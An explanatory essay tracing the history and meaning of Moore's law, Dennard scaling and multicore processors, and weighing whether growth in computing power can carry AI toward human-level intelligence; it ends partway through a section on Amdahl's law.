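# Moore's law, Moore's second law, and whether growth in computing power can sustain progress in machine intelligence

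## What Moore's law measures and what it leaves out

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, which most writers put at two years. Gordon Moore, who then directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965. The law describes an industry trend, and no law of physics requires it to continue. Moore's second law, which some writers call Rock's law after the investor Arthur Rock, is that the cost of a leading chip factory also rises exponentially. By the usual estimate, it doubles every four years.

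Since the 1970s, engineers and futurists have used Moore's law to predict that ever cheaper hardware would eventually produce machines as intelligent as people. People use the name "Moore's law" for at least five quantities, which have grown at different speeds, and researchers disagree about what counts as a machine as intelligent as a person. Whether the record supports the prediction depends on which quantity and which definition one uses.

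### Transistors, chips, fabs and process nodes

A transistor is a switch that an electrical signal turns on or off. A computer does arithmetic and stores data by combining enormous numbers of these switches. In the 1950s engineers wired individual transistors together by hand on circuit boards, with other components such as resistors (which limit current) and capacitors (which hold charge). An integrated circuit, or chip, puts these components and their wiring on a single piece of silicon. Fairchild's first silicon chip, announced in 1961, had four transistors. By 2015 manufacturers could economically place more than ten billion on one chip, the lithography specialist Chris Mack wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*.

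Chips come from factories called fabs. A fab starts with a wafer, a thin round disc of silicon, and uses light to print the pattern of transistors and wires onto it, a process called lithography. After many rounds of lithography, machines cut the wafer into separate chips. Defects ruin some of them, and the share that work is called the yield. Mack puts yields at around 20 percent in the 1970s and 80 to 90 percent by 2015.

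A process node is one generation of manufacturing technology. The industry first named nodes after the capacity of the memory chips it was making, and from the early 1990s after the size of the features on a chip, in nanometres (billionths of a metre). A "3 nm" process is newer than a "5 nm" one and packs transistors more densely, but the number no longer matches any measured length.

### Five quantities with one name

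The meaning of the term has changed, as Ilkka Tuomi showed in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002). In the 1980s people used it to mean that the number of transistors per chip doubled every 18 months. Around 1990 they began applying the same rate to microprocessor power, and later in the 1990s to the computing power that a fixed sum buys.

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) tracked the number of components per chip at which the cost per component is lowest, which was then about 50. Each component costs more on a simpler chip, because a packaged piece of silicon costs nearly the same however little is on it, and more on a very crowded chip, because more of the finished chips are defective. Moore counted components of every kind, but later versions of the law often count only transistors, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks has noted.

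The cost per component is the price of a square centimetre of finished silicon multiplied by the area each component takes up. For decades fabs kept the price per area roughly level while the components shrank. Mack estimates that over fifty years the cost of a transistor on a chip fell from $30, in 2015 money, to about a billionth of a dollar, which is some 35 halvings, or one every 17 months. If the price per area rises as fast as components shrink, the cost per component can stop falling while the number of components on a chip keeps rising. Moore's second law matters here because a manufacturer has to recover the cost of the fab from the wafers it makes. Tuomi observes that Moore's 1965 argument in effect treated the cost of building and financing factories as fixed and negligible.

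A processor's speed is the number of steps it completes in a second. For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and drew less power, a relationship known as Dennard scaling, so speed rose along with transistor counts. The relationship broke down in the early 2000s. Transistor counts kept climbing, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on a chip, which helps a program only if it can divide its work among them.

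Operations per dollar, or price-performance, is the number of calculations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. In AI, the usual unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Price-performance depends on the price and speed of transistors and on the seller's profit. It also depends on chip design, because engineers can devote more of a chip to arithmetic and less to other functions.

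The final quantity is the total computation spent on a task, which equals price-performance multiplied by the money spent on hardware and the time the hardware runs. For an AI model, this includes training compute, the operations a developer uses to build the model, and inference compute, the operations the finished model uses to answer a question or work on a task. Total computation can grow much faster than anything Moore described because developers can also spend more money and run the hardware for longer. If price-performance doubles every two years, then after ten years a developer with the same budget can run a computation 32 times as large. A developer who also spends 100 times as much can run one 3,200 times as large, but better hardware accounts for only a factor of 32.

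The choice among these quantities explains part of the dispute over whether Moore's law ever held. Tuomi examined component counts, processor performance, computing power and quality-adjusted prices, found that the common versions of the law had failed, and concluded that it "never was valid". Mack judges Moore's ten-year forecast of component counts very nearly right, because the industry came within a factor of two of the predicted thousandfold rise. That error is small, so Tuomi's conclusion seems too harsh for component counts over Moore's first decade. His objection is stronger against the claims about computing power, which predictions of machine intelligence depend on.

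### The arithmetic of doubling

If a quantity doubles every *T* months, after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*T*. With a doubling time of 18 months, it doubles about 6.7 times in ten years (120 months), which makes it about 100 times larger.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | After 10 years | After 20 years | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 59% | about 100-fold | about 10,000-fold | 15 years |
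| 24 months | 41% | 32-fold | about 1,000-fold | 20 years |
| 30 months | 32% | 16-fold | about 250-fold | 25 years |

Changing the assumed doubling time by a few months greatly changes a long-range forecast. Forecasts based on doubling times of 18 and 30 months differ by a factor of six after ten years and 40 after twenty.

Mistakes about the target affect a forecast less. If a forecaster predicting when computers will reach some level of power sets that level ten times too low, the target is 3.3 doublings too low. The forecast date is then five years too early if computing power doubles every 18 months, and a little over eight years too early if it doubles every 30 months. This is why people could make dated predictions about computers matching the brain while their estimates of the brain's computing power were very rough.

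On an ordinary graph, a steadily doubling quantity stays near the bottom for most of its history and then rises steeply off the top. Writers on the subject therefore nearly always use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount. In Moore's 1965 graph, each notch is a doubling. Brooks explains that the notch marked 3 stands for 2 to the power 3, or 8 components, and the notch marked 13 for 8,192. Steady exponential growth appears on such a graph as a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend means that the rate has changed.

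The same logarithmic scale makes large departures from the trend look small. If a chip has half the expected number of components, that shortfall matters to a buyer, but a reader will barely notice it on a graph that covers sixty years and thirty doublings, because the chip sits only one doubling below the line.

### From transistors to capable machines

The argument from Moore's law to machine intelligence consists of three claims: more transistors make operations cheaper, cheaper operations let people run larger computations, and larger computations produce more capable machines. Any one of these claims can be true even if the other two are false.

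More transistors make operations cheaper only if the transistors get cheaper or faster and designers find a use for them. Mack wrote in 2015 that few chips came close to the ten billion transistors that manufacturing then allowed, largely because chip design had not kept up. Engineers can also make operations cheaper without changing the transistors, by finding a better layout for the kind of arithmetic a task needs.

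Cheaper operations make larger computations possible, but buyers may prefer to do the same work for less money. Much of the gain from Moore's law went toward such savings. Manufacturers put small, cheap chips into cars, appliances and toys, and most of those products did not need the largest chip a fab could make. Even if prices do not fall, a company can run a larger computation by spending more.

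The step from larger computations to more capable machines is the hardest to establish. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call it crude to define advanced AI by the amount of computation that went into it, since the same amount can yield different capabilities. Methods and data also matter, and a better method can match an earlier result with less computation.

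Researchers in the field have not treated hardware as the only source of progress. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 respondents which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, allowing several choices (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Of these respondents, 37.3 percent chose faster computing hardware, compared with 47.9 percent for cognitive science and 39.6 percent for artificial neural networks.

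In a larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers in 2023 how much progress would have been lost if the past decade had supplied only half as much of some input. Respondents estimated that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most, and halving researchers' effort or the progress in algorithms the least. But the estimates for all five inputs were fairly close together, which Grace and colleagues take as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress. These answers deserve only modest weight, because so many people replied "0%" or "100%" that Grace and colleagues suspect some misread the question.

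Progress in AI could therefore continue even if Moore's law ended, because developers could still spend more money or find better methods. Another decade of doubling also would not guarantee a machine that thinks as well as a person.

### What counts as human-level

Human-level machine intelligence loosely means a machine that can do the intellectual work people do about as well as they can. Many people now call much the same thing artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Predicting when it will arrive requires a more exact definition.

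Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that can do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second definition is harder to meet in three ways. It covers every task, so a single exception is enough to postpone the event. Machines must outperform the people who do the job, rather than match a typical person. They must also be cheaper than those workers, whereas Müller and Bostrom set no limit on cost. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people hold.

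The median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave even odds of such a machine by 2040. For Grace and colleagues' version, the combined forecast reached even odds in 2047. The surveys were ten years apart and reached different people, so the seven-year difference doesn't measure the effect of the wording. The 2023 survey gives better evidence of that effect, because Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast for that question reached even odds in 2116, 69 years later. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why they aren't. Respondents saw the occupation question after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about real jobs may have made them more cautious.

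Whether AGI already exists can also depend on how it is defined. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead require the full mental range of a well-educated adult. They score models on tests of human cognition, with 100 percent counting as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent.

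In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president Greg Brockman said he thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said it had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Others disagree. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher interviewed by George Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, holds that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and would not need vast computing power to answer a simple query. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that different definitions of AGI measure different things, so more evidence of what machines can do will not settle which one to use.

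The condition about price matters most to anyone studying hardware. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) distinguishes AI that can do what a person does at any cost from AI that can do it for what a person would cost, and gives the example of a system that costs ten billion dollars a year to run. Such a system could satisfy Müller and Bostrom's definition on the day it first worked. To compete with a worker who earns $100,000 a year, its cost would have to fall by a factor of 100,000, which takes between 16 and 17 halvings. If this reduction came entirely from hardware prices halving every two years, it would take about 33 years. A system that initially cost ten times as much as the worker would take under seven years.

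## 1965 to 1975: Moore's forecast and its revision

Moore's first version of the law was an argument about cost, written when most customers thought chips too expensive. *Electronics* magazine had asked him to forecast the next ten years of semiconductor components for its 35th anniversary issue. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that the main buyer was the military, because a chip cost much more than the same circuit built from separate parts. Critics also doubted that yields could be good enough. Factories were making single transistors with yields of 10 to 20 percent. At 20 percent, the critics reasoned, a chip with eight transistors would work about once in 400,000 attempts (0.2 to the power 8). But by 1965, Moore reported, ordinary chips had yields comparable with those of single devices.

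### Why one size of chip is the cheapest

Moore plotted the cost per component against the number of components on a chip and got a U-shaped curve. At the time, packaging cost far more than the silicon inside, so adding a component to a simple chip cost almost nothing and lowered the cost per component. As more components were added, yields fell, which eventually outweighed the saving and raised the cost per component.

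A simple formula, which Moore did not use, gives a cost curve of the same shape. Suppose a chip costs *C* to make and holds *N* components, each with a small probability *p* of being defective. The chip works only if every component does, so the yield is about e^(−*pN*), and each component on a working chip costs *C* / (*N* × e^(−*pN*)). This cost is lowest when *N* = 1/*p*. Moore's 1965 optimum of 50 components would correspond to a defect rate of 2 percent per component. Halving the defect rate doubles the optimal number of components and halves the cost of each.

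On Moore's curves, the optimum was about 10 components per circuit in 1962, and he expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much as in 1965. These figures imply a doubling every 14 to 16 months, a little slower than the yearly doubling people remember the article for.

The yearly rate came from a different graph, which showed component counts for actual devices. Tuomi points out that Moore moved from the cost curves to these devices and simply presented them as the minimum-cost ones. The graph had five points and no product names. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* identifies the products using work by David Laws of the Computer History Museum. Laws matched a 1967 photograph of Fairchild chips to a note on Moore's memo paper.

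| Year | Fairchild device | Components | Exact yearly doubling from 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | Half of a shift-register stage | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop, which stores one bit | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | Decade counter, which counts to ten | 58 | 64 |

The 1963 device is the least certain because the photograph shows a chip with 33 components, too many for the point on the graph. Laws thinks the photographer substituted this chip for the simpler one listed here.

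In 1965, Moore forecast that a chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975. Doubling every year from a single transistor in 1959 gives almost the same number, 65,536. He based his forecast of a thousandfold rise over ten years on five products from one company, the last of which was still in the laboratory. He later said he had never expected the extrapolation to be precise.

Moore was fairly cautious about the rate in the article. He expected it to hold in the short term and called the longer term "a bit more uncertain", though he saw "no reason to believe it will not remain nearly constant" for at least the next decade. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996) quotes this sentence without the word "not", which makes Moore seem to doubt his own forecast.

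Moore was more confident that such chips were possible. Engineers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, so 65,000 components would fit on about a quarter of a square inch. Raising yields would take engineering effort but no new science. He was less sure that anyone should build such chips, because assembling large systems from smaller, separately packaged chips might be cheaper.

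### The 1975 analysis

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, reviewed the record at an engineering conference. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) estimated that the number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959, and divided this growth into three factors.

Chips had grown to about 20 times their earlier area, and the lines on them had narrowed from about 25 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in 1961 to 5 in 1975. The space a component needs depends on the square of its dimensions, and Moore estimated from the trend in line widths and spacings that about 32 times as many components could fit in the same area. Together, larger chips and finer features explain a 640-fold increase. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness". Engineers had learned to waste less of the surface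 on wiring and on the gaps that isolate components from each other, and they had shrunk the components themselves toward the smallest size the process could print.

Because the factors multiply, they are easier to compare in doublings. Of the 16 doublings since 1959, larger chips account for about 4.3, finer dimensions for 5 and cleverness for 6.7. Moore thought that cleverness, the largest contributor, was nearly exhausted.

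His reason was a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device (CCD), which stores information as packets of electric charge and passes them along a row of electrodes. The components inside the array need no separate electrical contacts, and the electrodes can sit as close together as the manufacturing process allows. This left little wasted space to remove, so Moore estimated that better layouts could raise density by at most another factor of four. He saw no comparable obstacle to larger chips or finer lines. Manufacturers could keep reducing defects as long as it was profitable, and components were still far larger than the limits set by the structure of matter. He therefore expected growth to slow over the next few years to a rate that, by the end of the decade, "might approximate a doubling every two years".

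Moore had expected complexity to keep doubling every year until about 1980 because he knew Intel was developing larger CCD memories. These failed because their packaging gave off alpha particles, a form of radiation, and a single particle could wipe out several bits. Intel dropped the line after its first product, and growth slowed almost at once to a doubling every two years. Moore had predicted the new rate correctly but expected it to begin five years later than it did. By 1980, complexity that had doubled every year since 1975 would be almost six times as high as complexity that had doubled every two years.

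Tuomi says the 1965 forecast had not come true, because no chip with 64,000 components existed in 1975. The last point on Moore's graph was a CCD memory holding 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at roughly 32,000 components, but his calculation of the three factors assumed about 64,000. Tuomi also doubts that the CCD memory was the cheapest chip per component, as the law required, since Intel soon withdrew it. Intel's 8080 processor, a much more typical product of the period, had 4,500 transistors.

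Tuomi's criticism most weakens Moore's estimate of how much cleverness contributed. Moore credited cleverness with whatever growth the other two factors could not explain, so if the true count was 32,000, its contribution was 50-fold instead of 100-fold. The growth rate would hardly change, because halving a thousandfold rise removes only one of the ten doublings in ten years, which lengthens the doubling time from 12 months to 13.

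A larger problem is that Moore had switched from chips with the lowest cost per component, in the 1965 law, to the most complex chips on sale, in the 1975 graph. The graph included no chips from 1965 to 1968 because, as Moore explained in 1979, he had found hardly any products from those years that came close to the possible limit. Fabs could make more complex chips than designers knew how to use, until calculators and memory chips provided simple designs that sold in large numbers. Tuomi notes that most of the Intel chips in Moore's 1979 paper had between a tenth and a thousandth of the components the curve allowed.

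### Where the 18 months came from

Moore gave a doubling time of one year in his 1965 paper and two years in his 1975 paper. Neither paper gave 18 months, the figure that later became the most popular, but Schaller reports that Moore chose it in 1975, and Intel's website stated in 2002 that he had predicted it in 1965.

In *No Exponential is Forever*, a 2003 talk, Moore credited the figure to his Intel colleague Dave House, who was estimating processor performance. Transistors were doubling in number every two years and also getting faster, so House expected performance to double in less than two years. Moore's data showed that the performance of Intel's processors had actually doubled about every 20 months since 1971.

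Moore told his audience, "I never said 18 months." The figure does not appear in his two famous papers, but he had used it elsewhere. In the 1996 film *Nanometers and Gigabucks*, he said that the slowdown he predicted in 1975 still allowed complexity to double every year and a half. In an interview for Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, he said that the industry had been doubling every 18 months for a while.

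The doubling times of 18 and 24 months could both come from the data in the 1975 analysis. Without cleverness, larger chips and finer dimensions had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. Cleverness accounted for the rest of the growth, about 42 percent. In 2006 Moore said that he had rounded this share up to half "for simplicity's sake". Removing half of the growth turns a 12-month doubling time into 24 months. Schaller puts the share at one third, and Moore does much the same in the film. Removing a third gives 18 months. The two doubling times may therefore be the result of rounding the same share in opposite directions.

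Moore wrote that component counts would double every two years, and that rate fits better than 18 months. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,250 transistors, and its Pentium 4, in 2000, had 42 million. Starting from the first chip, a two-year doubling time predicts about 52 million transistors for 2000, 24 percent too high. An 18-month doubling time predicts nearly 1.5 billion, about 35 times the actual number. Tuomi found that the industry's own 2001 roadmap defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months but based its near-term forecasts for microprocessors on a doubling every three years.

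### Why the trend lasted

One proposed explanation for why growth stayed so regular is the experience curve, the observation that the cost of making a product tends to fall by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. If production grows exponentially, costs then fall exponentially. The Wikipedia article *Moore's law* links the law to "gains from experience in production".

The industry's record fits the pattern. During part of the 1970s, manufacturers made more transistors each year than in all earlier years combined. Moore estimated in 2003 that annual output had grown 300 million-fold in 35 years while the average transistor price fell from about a dollar to a fifth of a millionth of a dollar. These figures imply that the price fell by about 42 percent each time annual output doubled. They do not show whether rising output lowered the price or the falling price raised output,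 because cheaper transistors also attract more buyers. The experience curve also does not explain why demand grew quickly enough to absorb the added output.

Another explanation is that the law became a self-fulfilling prophecy, as Moore described it in a 1996 interview that Schaller quotes. Chip companies expected their rivals to keep to the curve and feared falling behind if they did not do the same. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American manufacturers' trade body, had formalised this expectation in its 1994 roadmap, which took the continuation of Moore's law as a central assumption and set out the technical advances the industry would need through 2010. Such a roadmap helps because no company makes everything a fab needs. A supplier of lithography machines can start work years early if it knows what its customers will want and when.

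Carver Mead, the Caltech professor whom Moore credits with naming the law, put even more weight on expectations. He said the law "is really about people's belief system" and that Moore "gave us permission to believe that it would keep going". But Mead also had technical grounds for his belief, having calculated how transistors would behave as they shrank and found that the trend could continue. Such confidence can bring an advance forward only if physics permits it.

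The best evidence for the self-fulfilling account is an acceleration that Moore described in 2006. For many years the industry introduced a new process generation, which doubled component density, about every three years. Once companies recognised the pattern, they moved to a new generation every two years to get ahead of their competitors, even though the work was getting harder and the cost of equipment was rising faster than revenue.

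But this account explains little about the early decades. In *How Intel Took Moore's Law from Idea To Ideology* (Schlender, 2002), Moore said that the law was not Intel's driving force in the beginning. He said the company moved the technology as fast as made sense and found that it stayed on much the same curve. Intel deliberately tried to live up to the law only "over the last few generations of technology", according to Moore. He later said he doubted that anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast.

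Competition probably did more to set the pace around 1980. Japanese companies were already making DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, by 1977, and a joint research programme that their government partly funded from 1976 to 1979 made them more competitive. For the 64-kilobit generation of chips, most American companies tried ambitious new techniques and ran into delays. Their Japanese rivals improved existing designs, reached the market almost two years earlier and dominated it. In earlier years, delays at a few American companies could have held back the whole industry, but now a late company lost its customers to competitors. This pressure could keep chip generations on schedule even if managers did not know about Moore's law.

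Tuomi rejects the idea that the law drove the industry at all. He argues that chips improved quickly because economic conditions were unusual and the industry could sell whatever it learned to make, and that people later chose the data that fitted the law. He found that the number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the 1970s, every 33 months after the 80386 processor of the 1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Intel's processor chips had held some memory since the 486 series, and the transistor count jumped when Intel moved more memory onto them. A Celeron processor from June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a few months later had 19 million.

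The choice of date also matters. 16-kilobit DRAM chips were available in 1976, but Tuomi suggests that 1983 may be the better date under Moore's original law, which uses the year when a chip was cheapest to make. An author who can shift each chip's date by several years can make many sets of data look like a straight line.

These findings rule out a law that fixed the number of transistors on every new product. They are weaker evidence against the influence of roadmaps, because roadmaps coordinated manufacturing processes and left each company to decide how many transistors to put on a chip. Manufacturing progressed more steadily than Intel's transistor counts. DRAM density doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, and the width of the lines on chips halved about every six years from 1960 until the pace quickened in the 1990s.

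The long record also looks more uniform than it was because the law kept changing. It began as a claim about the cheapest chips and later became a claim about the most complex ones. By the early 1980s people were applying it mainly to the density of memory chips, and they later extended it to processor speed. Each version described the products that mattered most at the time, and the success of the previous version made it more credible. Moore wrote in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that by 1995 the name had come to cover almost anything in the industry that formed a straight line on a logarithmic graph.

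The causes of growth also changed. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) judges that Moore's predictions were generally correct but his reasons were sometimes wrong, because different factors mattered in different periods. The role of cleverness is disputed. Moore found in 1996 that DRAM chips had closely followed a line he calculated without including cleverness, while *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (2021) maintains that it remained essential to keeping up with the law. Part of the disagreement may be over what to count as cleverness, because printing lines narrower than the wavelength of the light used also takes ingenuity, but Moore's method attributes the result to finer dimensions.

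Extending the line into the future therefore requires assumptions about more than one process. When a source of growth runs out, as Moore thought cleverness had in 1975, the doubling time gets longer unless the other sources speed up or a new one replaces it.

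## 1974 to 2005: how smaller transistors made faster computers, and why the speed gains stopped

The finer dimensions in Moore's 1975 analysis also made computers faster, through Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. Dennard (1981) recalled that IBM formed a small group in 1970 to take advantage of expected advances in lithography. The group's best-known result is a set of rules for shrinking a transistor, which Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) published in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*.

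### Shrinking a transistor and its voltage together

The rules apply to the MOSFET, the kind of transistor in nearly all modern chips. Current flows along a channel between two contacts, the source and the drain. A third contact, the gate, sits above the channel on a thin layer of insulation. When the gate voltage rises above the threshold voltage, the channel conducts and the transistor is on. Below that threshold, the transistor is off, or nearly so.

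Shortening only the channel makes a transistor a poor switch, because the drain starts to influence the channel and the threshold voltage falls. Dennard and colleagues avoided this by dividing every dimension, including the thickness of the insulation, by the same factor *k*. They also divided the voltages by *k* and multiplied the concentration of impurities added to the silicon by *k*. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same throughout the transistor, so electrons travel as fast as before over a shorter distance.

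The other results follow in four steps:

1. Capacitance is the charge needed to raise the voltage by one volt. It is proportional to the transistor's area divided by the thickness of the insulation. The area falls by *k*² and the thickness by *k*, so capacitance falls by *k*.
2. The switching delay is capacitance times voltage divided by current. All three fall by *k*, so the delay falls by *k* and the chip can run at *k* times the frequency.
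3. The energy for each switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by *k*³. Power is this energy times the frequency, which has risen by *k*, so power per transistor falls by *k*².
4. Each transistor takes up 1/*k*² of its former area, so *k*² times as many fit in the same space. Power per unit area does not change.

*The Future of Computing Performance*, a 2011 National Research Council report, puts the typical value of *k* at 1.4 for each generation of chips. Since 1.4 squared is about 2, the same area holds twice as many transistors. Each one switches 1.4 times as fast on half the power, so the chip's total power stays the same. If every transistor is put to use, the chip can do 2.8 times as much work. Ten generations would give about a thousand times as many transistors, each about 30 times as fast, with no extra heat per unit area.

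Dennard and colleagues tested the rules with *k* = 5 by building transistors with insulation 100 and 20 nanometres thick. The two sets behaved much alike once the researchers rescaled current and voltage by a factor of five. They concluded that even with many more circuits on a chip, "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged".

They also reported two things that did not scale. The first was the speed of signals in wires. A wire's resistance rises by a factor of *k* when it shrinks, so a signal takes as long to cross it as before, even though the transistors at each end are faster. The second was the small current that leaks through a transistor when it is off. In 1974 this leakage mainly concerned designers of memory chips, but thirty years later it ended Dennard scaling.

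### How clock speeds rose

A processor's clock sets its speed. The IBM PC of 1981 ran at about 5 megahertz (5 million steps per second), and by 2000 processors had reached about 2 gigahertz (2 billion). This 400-fold rise is a doubling every 2.2 years.

Smaller transistors account for only part of the rise in clock speed. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found that clock frequency had roughly doubled with each generation, whereas Dennard's rules give a factor of 1.4. Much of the rest came from pipelining, which splits the handling of an instruction into short stages, like an assembly line, so that less has to happen in each clock cycle. According to the National Research Council, a cycle in the late 1980s lasted 60 to 90 times the delay of a basic logic circuit. By 2003–2004 it lasted 12 to 25 times that delay. Reducing the number of delays per cycle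 had therefore raised clock speeds about fourfold, but designers could not keep reducing it, because each stage needs time for some useful work.

These faster clocks exceeded the limit in Dennard's calculation, which keeps power per unit area constant only if frequency rises by no more than *k*. Manufacturers also held the voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, instead of lowering it as the rules required, so that new chips would work with existing systems. They could do this because they had switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws almost no power except while changing state. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that a CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar chip of the older type.

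From the mid-1990s the voltage fell in step with transistor size, to a little over 1 volt. Power per unit area still rose 30-fold, which Horowitz and colleagues attribute mainly to the techniques designers used to raise performance. By the early 2000s the most powerful processors were approaching 130 watts, which the National Research Council gives as the limit for air cooling.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

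A transistor's speed depends on the gap between the supply voltage and the threshold voltage. If engineers lower only the supply voltage, the transistor slows down, so they have to lower the threshold too. A lower threshold lets more current leak through when the transistor is off.

The leakage comes from the random motion of heat. An off transistor presents electrons with an energy barrier, and at any temperature a few electrons have enough energy to get over it. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier gets higher:

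leakage current ∝ e^(−*V*ₜₕ / (*α* × *V*ₜ))

Here *V*ₜₕ is the threshold voltage, *α* is a constant of about 1.3, and *V*ₜ is the thermal voltage, about 26 millivolts at room temperature. The thermal voltage depends only on temperature, so making the transistor smaller does not reduce it.

As a rule of thumb, leakage rises about tenfold each time the threshold drops by 100 millivolts. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, and leakage was small enough for designers to ignore. Lowering the threshold to 200 millivolts makes the leakage about a million times larger.

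In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (2006), Dennard, Cai and Kumar reported that by the 90 nm generation, with supply voltages of 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage made up a significant part of a fast chip's power. Lowering the supply and threshold voltages further would have increased the total power needed for the same performance. The insulation under the gate had also become so thin that electrons were tunnelling through it, and Dennard and his co-authors thought manufacturers could not make it any thinner without a better material.

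With the voltage fixed, the energy for each switch falls by a factor of only *k* instead of *k*³. The table shows the effects of one generation of shrinking by *k* = 1.4 under both conditions, assuming that the clock runs as fast as the transistors allow.

| Quantity | Voltage falls by *k* | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 2 times | 2 times |
| Switching speed | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
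| Energy per switch | 0.36 times | 0.71 times |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 times | unchanged |
| Power per unit area | unchanged | 2 times |

After two generations at a fixed voltage, a chip of the same size would give off four times as much heat. At each generation, a designer could avoid the extra heat by putting the old circuit in half the space and leaving the other half empty, but the new chip would then do only 1.4 times as much work as the previous one, instead of 2.8 times.

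Manufacturers instead stopped raising the clock speed. It levelled off at about 3.5 gigahertz in the early 2000s and was still near that figure more than a decade later. If it had kept doubling every 2.2 years from 2002, it would have passed 200 gigahertz by 2015.

Dennard scaling has no exact end date. Horowitz and colleagues saw voltage reductions slow at the 180 nm generation in the fastest processors and at 130 nm elsewhere, while Dennard and his co-authors put the turning point at 90 nm. The date usually given, about 2005, marks the end of this transition.

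Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips with ever more transistors would eventually have melted. The argument is convincing for the years when clock speeds were also increasing. But transistor counts kept rising after 2005, so Moore's law could continue without Dennard scaling once manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds.

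### Several processors on one chip

Designers still got more transistors with each generation and had to decide how to use them. Making a single processor more complex added little speed for the number of transistors it took. Intel engineers had a rule of thumb, called Pollack's rule, that doubling a processor's transistors made it only about 50 percent faster.

More complex processors were also less energy-efficient. The National Research Council cites an analysis of Intel's designs from the 486 to the Pentium 4 that removed the effect of better manufacturing. In that analysis, power consumption rose in proportion to performance raised to an exponent of 1.73. Built with the same technology, a Pentium 4 would be about six times as fast as a 486 but would draw 23 times the power, so each instruction would use about four times as much energy.

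The same relationship explains the appeal of putting several simpler processors, called cores, on one chip. A core designed to use half the power would keep about 67 percent of the speed. Two of them could do 34 percent more work than the original processor on the same total power, if the work could be split between them.

Some researchers had recommended multicore chips since the mid-1990s. The idea attracted little attention while single processors were improving by more than 50 percent a year, but manufacturers adopted it once that growth slowed. Recent designs have 16, 32 or more cores, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

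Opinions differed on how much this could achieve. Dennard and colleagues calculated in 2006 that two further generations could put four times as many processors on a chip, each 32 percent faster, without raising the total power. The chip would do about five times as much work, compared with about eight times under the original rules. They assumed that manufacturers could lower the voltage a little and make transistors more uniform.

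The National Research Council was less hopeful. It estimated that simpler cores could cut the energy per instruction by at most a factor of ten, and it expected power to limit even multicore chips within a decade.

### Amdahl's law

Extra cores help only with work that a program can divide among them. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this point in 1967 to defend the single fast processor. His paper, *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, opens with the claim, made by "prophets" for over a decade, that single computers had reached their limits.

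Suppose that a fraction *p* of a program's running time can be divided evenly among *N* processors and that the rest has to run on one. Amdahl's law gives the resulting gain in speed:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

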